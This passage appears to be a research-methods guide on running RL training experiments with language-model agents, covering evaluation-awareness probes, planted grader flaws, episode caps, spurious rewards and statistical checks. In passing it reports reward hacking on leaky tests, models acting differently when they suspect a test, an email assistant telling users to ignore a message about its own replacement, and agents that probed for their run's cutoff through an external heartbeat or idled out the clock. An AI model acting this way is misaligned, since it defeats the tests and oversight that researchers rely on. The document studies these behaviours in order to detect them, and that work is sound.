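A researcher can test a copy of a checkpoint directly without affecting the training run. The researcher shows the copy pairs of tasks, one with a planted flaw and one with a natural flaw of the same kind, and asks it to pick the planted one. A copy that can't distinguish them will be right about half the time. If it is right on 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so it may be guessing or doing slightly better than chance, and a clear result takes several hundred pairs.

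A high score shows that the planted flaws are recognizable. It doesn't establish that the policy used this information in training, because the question itself directs attention to the difference, and the policy wasn't asked that question in training.

A score near 50% is more reassuring, but only if the copy could do the task at all, and small models often struggle with unfamiliar questions. To test this, the researcher can include some obvious flaws, where a comment in the code labels the check as fake. If the copy misses those too, its failure on the realistic flaws means very little.

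The pairs also have to match in everything else. If all the natural flaws come from old programming exercises and all the planted ones from new exercises, the copy can succeed by recognizing the source.

### Reading the activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build probes, Singh and Chaudhary took pairs of prompts, one from an evaluation setting and one from ordinary use, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along that direction. The same method could score every training episode, including those with no voiced suspicion.

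The probe finds whatever separates the two sets of prompts. If one set consists of mathematics problems and the other of casual chats, the probe may detect mathematics. To build a probe for planted flaws, the researcher therefore needs to contrast them with natural flaws, and should test the probe on a type of flaw that was not used to build it.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. One test is to steer the model, adding or subtracting the direction as it runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against voiced awareness of evaluation made harmful actions more common in some test scenarios. This suggests that the awareness had been reducing such actions.

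Steering worked less well on the small models. With Singh and Chaudhary's vectors, it changed the verdict on 27% of the prompts on average, and on only 15.5% for one four-billion-parameter model. Combining steering with rewritten prompts raised the average to about 70%. All these figures measure how often the model changed its answer on whether a prompt was an evaluation, so they don't show whether its behaviour on a task would have changed. Steering can also disrupt a model generally, so a fair test would compare it with steering along a random direction at the same strength.

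### Comparing a planted flaw with a natural one

The most direct evidence comes from giving one checkpoint tasks with planted flaws and tasks with matching natural flaws, then comparing how often it exploits each kind. To plant a flaw that matches a natural gap like those in Zhang's leaky tests, for instance, the researcher could take a thorough set of tests and delete the cases with one kind of unusual input.

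The two kinds should be equally easy to find and should give the same reward. Otherwise, a difference in exploitation may have nothing to do with suspicion. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 episodes of each kind, using the earlier approximation for error rates, and more if many episodes come from the same task.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a similar comparison for a different purpose. They gave an email assistant a message recommending a replacement either for itself or for the user's Slack assistant, and measured how much more often it told the user to ignore the message about itself. Comparing this with the message about the Slack assistant controlled for the general tendency to ignore such emails.

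The comparison can't detect suspicion that applies equally to both kinds of flaw. If the whole environment looks like a test, the policy may leave all flaws alone, and the two rates will match. The voiced remarks and the probe scores are more useful in that case because they can show suspicion of the whole environment. A difference between the rates shows that the planted flaw is a poor substitute for the natural one, whether the cause is suspicion or an imperfect match.

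### When a deadline belongs to the task

Researchers dealt with artificial cutoffs before they trained language models as agents. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that have a real deadline from tasks that a researcher interrupts only to make training more convenient.

If the deadline is real, the remaining time is part of the state, the information that the best action depends on. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 at every further step. It should wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this, so its best strategy is never to jump.

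If the researcher imposed the deadline only for training, a timeout shouldn't count as the end of the task. Many training methods estimate the value of each state, which is the future reward the agent can expect from there. Pardo and colleagues use this estimate to set the training target for a step that earns reward r and leads to a new state s′:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ended} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

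Here v(s′) is the estimated value of the new state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the robot instead had to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, and could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This maximizes the distance covered, but the robot would have fallen over if the episode had continued.

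A coding agent might similarly submit whatever it has on its last turn. This is a real response to the treatment if the study is about work under a deadline, but an artifact of the cap if the study is about long tasks and the cap is only there to keep some episodes short. The researcher should decide which applies before looking at the results. In either case, GRPO has no value estimate to add at a timeout, so an unfinished attempt that scores zero counts as a failure.

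Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can anticipate a time limit that never changes if it knows how much time has passed. A language model that can see its whole transcript can count its turns, so it could learn to behave differently on the tenth turn even if no prompt mentions a limit of ten. It can't anticipate the cutoff this way if the limit varies unpredictably between episodes and nobody announces it.

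### Whether a cap alone teaches pacing

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, tested directly how a token cap affects what a model learns. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems, each for 90 steps of GRPO. Two copies, one with a cap of 8,000 tokens and the other with a cap of 16,000, earned a reward for any correct answer. The third also had a cap of 8,000, but earned a reward only if its answer was correct and stayed within a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Each problem came with an instruction that matched its budget, from a request to answer immediately to an assurance that there was plenty of time.

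They then tested all the models with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which effectively removed the caps. The table gives results for problems with the shortest and longest budgets.

| | Starting model | Cap of 16,000 | Cap of 8,000 | Reward for meeting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct within 1,000 tokens | 0.0% | 3.7% | 28.4% | 73.3% |
| Correct at any length, 1,000-token budget | 40.7% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
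| Mean tokens, 1,000-token budget | 7,554 | 5,120 | 1,892 | 472 |
| Mean tokens, 8,000-token budget | 8,977 | 5,599 | 2,413 | 1,124 |

The lower cap made answers much shorter, and they stayed short when it no longer applied. But neither of the two models that trained on correctness alone adapted much to the instruction. The model with the 8,000-token cap wrote 28% more when the instruction allowed plenty of time, and the model with the 16,000-token cap wrote 9% more. The model with the budget reward wrote more than twice as much. (Another table in the paper gives 421 and 1,409 tokens for this model, which would make the adjustment larger still.)

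The starting model's results suggest how a cap shortens answers. With the longest budget, it answered 31.1% of problems correctly, but only 22.8% within 8,000 tokens, so about a quarter of its correct answers were too long for the lower cap. In training, a correct answer of that length would have received no reward, while a shorter one would have been rewarded. This difference is enough to make answers shorter, even if the model can't detect the cap.

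So a fixed cap taught brevity rather than pacing, but a cap that varied might still teach pacing. If the real cap had changed from problem to problem to match the stated budget, it would have cut off every answer that ran over, and those answers would have earned zero, as they do under the budget reward. The important differences seem to be that the limit varied and that the instruction let the model anticipate it.

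Each condition appears to have had only one training run, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The safest conclusion for an experiment on episode length is that the policy trained on short episodes may become brief in general. If it later does worse on long problems, the cause may be this brevity rather than anything it learned about the problems.

### Showing the time that is left

A fully trained model's response to a limit can depend heavily on how the limit is presented. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents knew that each message used up time at 150 words per minute. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, while others also saw the remaining time at every turn.

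With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, agents that knew only the total time allowed reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When agents could see the remaining time, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). Offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the agents that could see the remaining time accepted them far more often. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

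The near-perfect results with turn limits rule out a simple inability to negotiate. But a turn limit also removes the penalty for writing long messages, so the results aren't a clean comparison of two ways to measure time. Sehgal and colleagues accept this and ran further conditions to find out what the countdown contributed. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| What agents received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
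|---|---|---|---|
| The total time, once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| The total time, at every turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| The remaining time, at every turn | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |

Repeating the total time helped much less than showing a countdown of the remaining time. In a separate batch, agents were told to keep track of the time themselves. This raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, more than the countdown did, but slightly lowered that of GPT-5-mini. A reminder to act with urgency, with no number in it, also worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. The countdown's benefit was statistically significant in only five of the ten model configurations in the main experiment, partly because some models hardly ever reached a deal with or without it.

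A countdown is part of the treatment in an experiment on episode length. If the long arm's interface displays the remaining steps and the short arm's doesn't, the arms differ in the information the policy receives as well as in episode length. The policy may also anticipate a limit on turns more than a limit on seconds, even if both end episodes at about the same point.

Models have some basis for estimating time without a clock. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), six models had to pick which of two answers had taken longer to generate, given that both came from the same model at a constant speed. The smaller models were right 67% and 80% of the time, and the larger ones between 84% and 92%, mostly by comparing the length of the text. Wang and colleagues also report that models gave shorter answers, without losing accuracy, when a user claimed to be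 in a hurry. However, comparing two finished texts is much easier than tracking time while working, and tool calls of unpredictable duration would make token counts an unreliable guide to elapsed time.

### Finishing on time with a smaller budget

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep to time limits given in seconds. They measured how long a model took on each question without a limit, then set the limit at 0.75 times that and gave the model a timer it could check. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-8B finished on time after different kinds of training. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

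| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Examples that kept to a time limit | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| The same examples, then ordinary GRPO | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| The same examples, then GRPO with a time limit in the reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating examples. Ordinary GRPO, which didn't reward finishing on time, then undid much of it on the two mathematics sets. When the reward included a time limit, the model kept the gain and improved a little further on AIME and GPQA. That further improvement is uncertain. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which case the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is only two more correct answers.

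Ma and colleagues gave no reward for a late answer, and for a correct answer on time they gave a reward that rose with the share of the budget used. This discouraged stopping early as well as running over. The trained model wrote longer reasoning when it had more time, while the original Qwen models changed the length of theirs only slightly. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model learns to adjust to a limit when the reward depends on that limit and the model can find out what it is. It also suggests checking whether the starting checkpoint was trained with time limits. If it was, the policy may begin with a pacing habit, which ordinary GRPO can then weaken at a different rate in each arm.

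### What agents expect to need

To plan around a cap, an agent must also predict how much work remains. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five leading models in four environments, including fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse. They first recorded each agent working without a budget. They then showed the same model the record up to a given turn and asked it either to give a range for the resources it would still need or to declare the task impossible.

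In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On successful bug fixes, the budget still needed fell within the model's estimated range only 6.5% to 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. The models were also slow to recognize failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent that makes these errors is likely to hit a cap it knows about, because it expected to finish sooner.

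Lin and colleagues asked their questions outside the original run because answering uses tokens, which would have changed the resource use they wanted to predict. A researcher can apply the same method to a training experiment by replaying the beginning of a logged episode to a copy of a saved checkpoint and asking how many steps it expects to have left. If a copy trained under a cap of ten answers "about two" after eight steps, and a copy trained under a cap of fifty doesn't, the first copy has probably learned its limit. But a copy that answers wrongly may still have learned to behave differently near the cap without being able to explain it.

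The newest models vary widely in how well they keep to a requested duration. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for a task was 16 times as long, Astra worked for 12.1 times as long, Sol for 5.0 times and Fable for 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need.

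An agent can keep to its time limit without working the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify from the transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. A log of clock time would record these as long episodes. The agents' forecasts in their study tended to be too high, while Lin and colleagues found estimates that were too low. The two studies measured different resources with different models, so a pilot has to establish whether a particular policy's estimates are too high or too low.

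### Looking for anticipation in behaviour

If a policy anticipates its step limit, its behavior should change as the limit approaches, whatever it can say about the limit. For each step, the researcher can calculate how often the policy submits its work, attempts an exploit or checks its answer, and plot these rates against the number of steps remaining. If submissions jump two steps before the end under both a cap of 10 and a cap of 50, the policy is probably pacing itself to the cap. If they rise around step 8 under both caps, the natural length of the task is a more likely explanation.

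The plot can mislead because the episodes that reach the last few steps tend to involve harder tasks or an agent that is stuck. Suppose 30% of the episodes still running at step 9 end in a submission at that step under the short cap, compared with 10% under the long cap. Counting only episodes that reached step 9 makes the comparison fairer, but the two policies have trained differently and may reach that step with different kinds of task. Giving both policies the same tasks and reporting the results by task reduces this problem.

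A stronger test is to run a single checkpoint, without further training, under its usual cap (say, 10 steps), a higher cap (say, 50) and no cap. If the policy can't see the limit, its behaviour over the first ten steps should be the same on average in all three conditions, and any difference means that the limit leaked into the prompt or the environment. A policy that still rushes to submit at step 9 with no cap has learned a habit tied to the number of steps taken, like the robot that falls over at the finish, but one that keeps working normally past step 10 probably has no such habit.

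If the interface displays the limit, the researcher can change the displayed number and leave the real cap alone. With a real cap of 50, one set of episodes displays a limit of 10 and the other a limit of 50. Over the first ten steps, only the display differs, so any difference in behaviour must come from what the policy read. (After step 10, the policy in the first set can discover that the display was wrong, so the comparison should stop there.)

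To keep the policy from anticipating the cutoff, a researcher can hide the step limit and draw a new one for each episode, for example from 5 to 15 steps in the short arm and from 40 to 60 in the long arm. The policy can still learn that its episodes are usually short, but no particular step is reliably the last. This changes the treatment slightly by giving each arm a range of limits instead of one, and the plan should describe it that way.

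An agent with tools might also try to find out when its run will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues (2026), who reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs had probed for this with an external "heartbeat". The training logs should therefore record commands that read timers or process limits, start background processes or send repeated signals to an outside service. Some of these commands have ordinary uses, so a person has to read the surrounding steps. If they become more common during training in one arm, that arm's policy may have learned more about its cutoff than the prompts contained.

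## Using the results of the checks in the analysis

The checks take work, but researchers can't safely replace them by inferring from the models' performance whether the training runs differed as intended. If the models trained with the supposedly unreliable grader do worse, the grader was not necessarily unreliable, and if they do equally well, it may still have been. Some models improve a great deal even when their rewards have nothing to do with correctness.

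### Large gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. In one condition, every answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whatever its content, so the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates were both 50% and its J was zero. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, had risen by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A researcher who judged the graders by these gains would think the random one was about three quarters as good as the perfect one.

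Only Qwen models gained much from flawed rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse. The gains were also smaller on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than any of the models. There, the flawed rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

The cause is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code that it can't run. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and other answers 28.0%. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and even 100% code would have raised it only to 60.9%. The shift towards code therefore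 explains at most a little more than half of the gain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, performance improved steadily only with correct rewards, not random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise reports only marginal gains on LiveMathBench, a test without signs of memorization. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right gives a random grader fewer wrong answers to reward.

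None of these explanations covers the newest results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems, using an OLMo2 model partway through its original training. They also trained two checkpoints of that model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation either.

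A researcher checking a grader doesn't need to settle this dispute. Very different graders can lead to similar outcomes. Outcomes can also vary widely with the same grader. For example, two OLMo checkpoints that both began at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

An extra arm with random rewards is still useful as a baseline. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, subtracting this arm's gain leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points as the benefit of rewarding the right answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt, a comparison that needs no extra training.

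### Deciding in advance what counts as a difference

The plan should specify the smallest gap between arms that would count as delivering the treatment. If the assigned gap in false-positive rate is 20 percentage points, the researcher might require at least 15. A small p-value isn't enough, because it is only evidence that the gap isn't zero. With 10,000 independent wrong outputs in each arm, false-positive rates of 2.0% and 2.5% differ significantly, but that gap is only half a point, far below the required 15.

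An estimate above the minimum difference isn't enough to pass a check, because its interval may extend below the minimum. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter agent on simulated office requests and preregistered the rules for judging the results. One rule required an average advantage of at least 5 points, in the same direction in every pair of runs. The result passed with an estimate of 5.4 points, although its 95% interval ran from −1.0 to 12.2. Under a stricter rule, a check would pass if the whole interval lay above the minimum, fail if the whole interval lay below it, and be unresolved if the interval included it.

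The interval should treat each training run as one observation, because even thousands of outputs from one run can't show how much the next run would differ, however precisely they measure that run. Suppose five pairs of runs have gaps of 16, 18, 19, 20 and 24 points. The mean is 19.4, and the 95% interval with five observations runs from 15.7 to 23.1, so its lower end is just above a minimum of 15.

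Outcomes can vary much more between runs than this. In one of Mao and colleagues' conditions, 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, while the best gained 66.5. When Sakib repeated one run on a different type of processor, its average success over training rose from 0.852 to 0.902. That change was larger than the difference between the arms of the experiment.

With so few runs, some tests can't produce a small p-value however large the effect is. An exact sign-flip test on paired runs assumes that, without a treatment effect, each pair's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. The one-sided p-value is lowest when all five differences are positive, at 1/32, or 0.031. The lowest two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so a plan that requires two-sided significance at 5% can't succeed with five pairs, even if the arms differ by 40 points,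 but it can with six.

A check can also be so strict that it often fails when the manipulation works. Suppose the true gap is 20 points, the gaps in individual pairs have a standard deviation of 3, and the check requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 15 points. With five pairs, the check passes about 79% of the time. Raising the minimum to 17 points cuts this to about 40%, so a working manipulation would usually fail. The 15-point minimum almost meets the 80% rule that Zhang adopted after two failed checks, and would meet it with a sixth pair. Requiring every run to pass also makes a check stricter. If all ten runs must fall within a range that each has a 95% chance of hitting, a sound experiment passes only 60% of the time.

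When a check fails, the researcher should test the check before blaming the treatment. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published model with a budget of four training runs. A run counted against the budget only after automatic checks of the code and configuration passed. More of the investigated failures came from defects in the checks than from defects in the runs.

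### Why failed runs should stay in the analysis

If three of ten runs fail a check, dropping them may leave groups that are no longer comparable, even if the runs were originally assigned at random, because the treatment can affect which runs fail. Social scientists often drop participants in this way. The political-science paper on dropping subjects, mentioned earlier, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had excluded people after a manipulation check or another check made after treatment.

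A hypothetical experiment shows how large the bias can be. One arm trains with a flawed grader and the other is the control, with ten runs in each. In both arms, five runs learn quickly and end at 70% accuracy, and five learn slowly and end at 50%. Both arms average 60%, so the flawed grader does no harm. But slow policies keep producing the kind of wrong answer that the flawed grader rewards, so its measured false-positive rate is 20% in the slow runs and only 8% in the fast ones. A researcher who keeps only the flawed-grader runs with a rate of at least 15% drops the five fast runs and compares the slow ones, at 50%, with the whole control arm, at 60%. The flawed grader then appears to lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

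Dropping the control runs with the same seeds would solve this only if each seed produced a fast learner in both arms or a slow one in both, which is unlikely once the rewards differ. Equal numbers of failures in both arms wouldn't solve it either, because different kinds of runs could fail in each. In the paper's survey experiment, similar shares of participants failed the check in two conditions (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one condition and 63.7% in the other.

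It is safe to exclude a run for a failure that occurs before the first training update, because the treatment can't yet have affected the policy. The researcher can fix the problem and start again.

A bug found later can also justify excluding a run, if the researcher identifies it without using the results. For example, a log of code versions might show that one run used last week's grader. The researcher should then check every arm for the same bug, rerun the affected seeds with the correct code, and report the original runs separately. It helps if the person who decides on exclusions hasn't seen the scores, because people tend to look for bugs in the runs that disappoint them.

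This exception doesn't cover bugs that depend on what the policy does. If the grader crashes on very long answers, it will crash more often in runs whose policies began writing longer answers. Excluding those runs selects on behaviour that training may have caused. The researcher can keep them in the main analysis, or fix the grader and rerun every seed in every arm.

### The effect of assignment and the effect per point

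When the arms differ less than planned, the most defensible result is the effect of assignment, which medical researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. It compares all runs in the arms they were assigned to. Suppose a researcher wanted the false-positive rates in two arms to differ by 20 percentage points, but the logs show a difference of 8, and the arm with the worse grader scores 4 points lower. The effect of assignment is then a 4-point loss from switching from one configuration to the other. Estimating it requires no assumption about which part of the configuration caused the loss.

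To estimate the harm done by the false-positive rate itself, the researcher can divide one difference by the other:

$$\text{harm per point} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome}}{\text{difference in delivered rate}} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5$$

Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the assigned arm, which changes the rate but doesn't depend on how any particular policy turned out. Plotting each run's outcome against its own measured rate would lose that independence and repeat Schachter's mistake with the anxious participants.

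The experiment provides no information about differences larger than 8 points, so it doesn't support multiplying 0.5 by 20 to conclude that the planned treatment would have caused a loss of 10 points. The ratio of 0.5 is also less certain than the effect of assignment. If the interval for the delivered difference ran from 2 to 14 points, a loss of exactly 4 would be compatible with anything from 0.3 to 2 points of harm per point, and if the interval included zero, the ratio would be useless.

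The division also assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through the false-positive rate, which is called the exclusion restriction. This is plausible if the code starts from a clean verdict and rewards a random share of rejections, but it often fails when researchers swap one grader for another. Gupta and Joshi note that the defective repair tests in Rajan's audit rejected correct solutions, so they replaced false positives with false negatives. Suppose the worse grader in the example also rejects more correct answers, and this accounts for 3 of the 4 points lost. The false-positive rate then accounts for only 1 point, or 0.125 per point of false-positive rate, and the estimate of 0.5 is four times too high. The specific error also matters, since Egashira and colleagues got very different results from graders that had the same kind of flaw but different trigger words.

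If the experiment varies both the grader and the episode length, the researcher can allow for two routes at once. In the invented four-arm experiment above, the lax grader raised the false-positive rate by 18 points and shortened episodes by 6 steps. The high cap raised the rate by 8 points and lengthened episodes by 16 steps. Suppose the lax grader lowered the final score by 4.2 points and the cap made no difference to it. If each point of false-positive rate changes the score by a, and each extra step changes it by b, then

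$$18a - 6b = -4.2 \qquad\qquad 8a + 16b = 0$$

The solution is a = −0.2 and b = 0.1. The cap seemed to do nothing because the longer episodes added 1.6 points and the extra grader errors took away 1.6. This still assumes that both effects are proportional and that the cap acted only through episode length and grader errors, but it is better than treating the second result as proof that length doesn't matter.

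### Correcting for imperfect checks

The ratio also requires the check to measure delivery correctly on average. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) gives a method without this requirement for survey experiments where each participant either takes in the treatment or doesn't. The method divides the effect of assignment by the share of participants who would take in the treatment if assigned to it, and estimates that share from three imperfect checks.

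Three checks are enough because they supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. The seven unknowns are the share of people who took in the treatment and each check's pass rates for people who did and people who didn't. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible patterns of results, and since the proportions add up to one, seven of them are independent. The method works only if, among treated people with the same background and the same true status, passing one check makes passing another no more likely.

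In one of Nakamura and Imai's examples, participants read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had taken in the tips. Their estimate of the tips' effect on these people is larger than the effect of assignment and smaller than the instrumental-variable estimate.

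Their framework also relaxes the exclusion restriction. Assignment may affect the outcomes of people who would be engaged in either condition, and it may affect engaged people by more than one route. But it must have no average effect on the outcomes of people who would be engaged in neither condition, and it must never make anyone less engaged.

The closest parallel in training is uptake of an exploit, if each run's policy either adopts it or doesn't. If assignment to the flawed grader lowers the score by 4 points on average and 40% of policies adopt the exploit, the average loss in those runs is 10 points. This is the total effect of the flawed grader in those runs, so it could include harm from false negatives as well as from the exploit. The framework can rely on a weaker assumption partly because it estimates a less specific effect.

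The calculation would also be wrong if the flawed grader slowed learning in the other 60% of runs, which is quite likely. Five runs are too few to estimate seven unknowns, and three checks based on the same logs would tend to have the same errors. For most training experiments, improving the trusted reference will help more than correcting statistically for a bad one.

### Reading the check and the outcome together

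An outcome counts as unchanged only if its interval excludes every difference large enough to matter. In another part of Sakib's experiment, the grader rejected 10% of successful episodes at random. One arm used a separate random draw for each episode, and the other used one draw for each group of eight. When all eight episodes succeed, rewards should differ within 57.0% of groups with separate draws and within no groups with shared draws. The logged rates were 55.8% (2,080 of 3,726 groups) and 0% (0 of 3,989), well within the registered tolerance.

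The check had clearly passed, but average success over training differed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033. The interval includes 0.03, which Sakib had set as the smallest difference worth claiming. Three pairs of runs were too few to rule out a difference that large, so Sakib calls the result inconclusive and does not claim that the effect is zero.

An experiment can also miss an effect because the outcome has little room to change. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) asked 205 Swiss residents to donate their conversations with a chatbot about upcoming votes. Some participants could choose in detail how researchers would use their data. They felt more in control, so the manipulation had worked, but they donated no more often than the others. Since 91.7% of all participants donated, there was little room for an increase.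 A training experiment has the same problem if every arm scores 95% on the final test.

The interpretations in the table apply only when both the check and the outcome have clear results. If the interval for either is too wide, the experiment needs more runs.

| Delivery check | Outcome | What the researcher can conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Changed | Assignment changed the outcome, and the factor is a plausible cause. Other differences between the arms may have contributed. | Report the effect of assignment. Compare the other error rate and the episode lengths before calculating an effect per point. |
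| Passed | Unchanged | The delivered difference had no effect large enough to matter for this model, task and amount of training. | Measure uptake, and confirm that the outcome had room to change. |
| Failed | Changed | Assignment changed the outcome, through a smaller difference than planned, through something the check didn't measure, or both. | Test the check for defects and look for other differences between the arms. Don't credit the planned difference. |
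| Failed | Unchanged | The planned experiment didn't take place, so the result is no evidence that the model tolerates the assigned level. | Report the levels actually delivered, fix the cause and run all arms again. |
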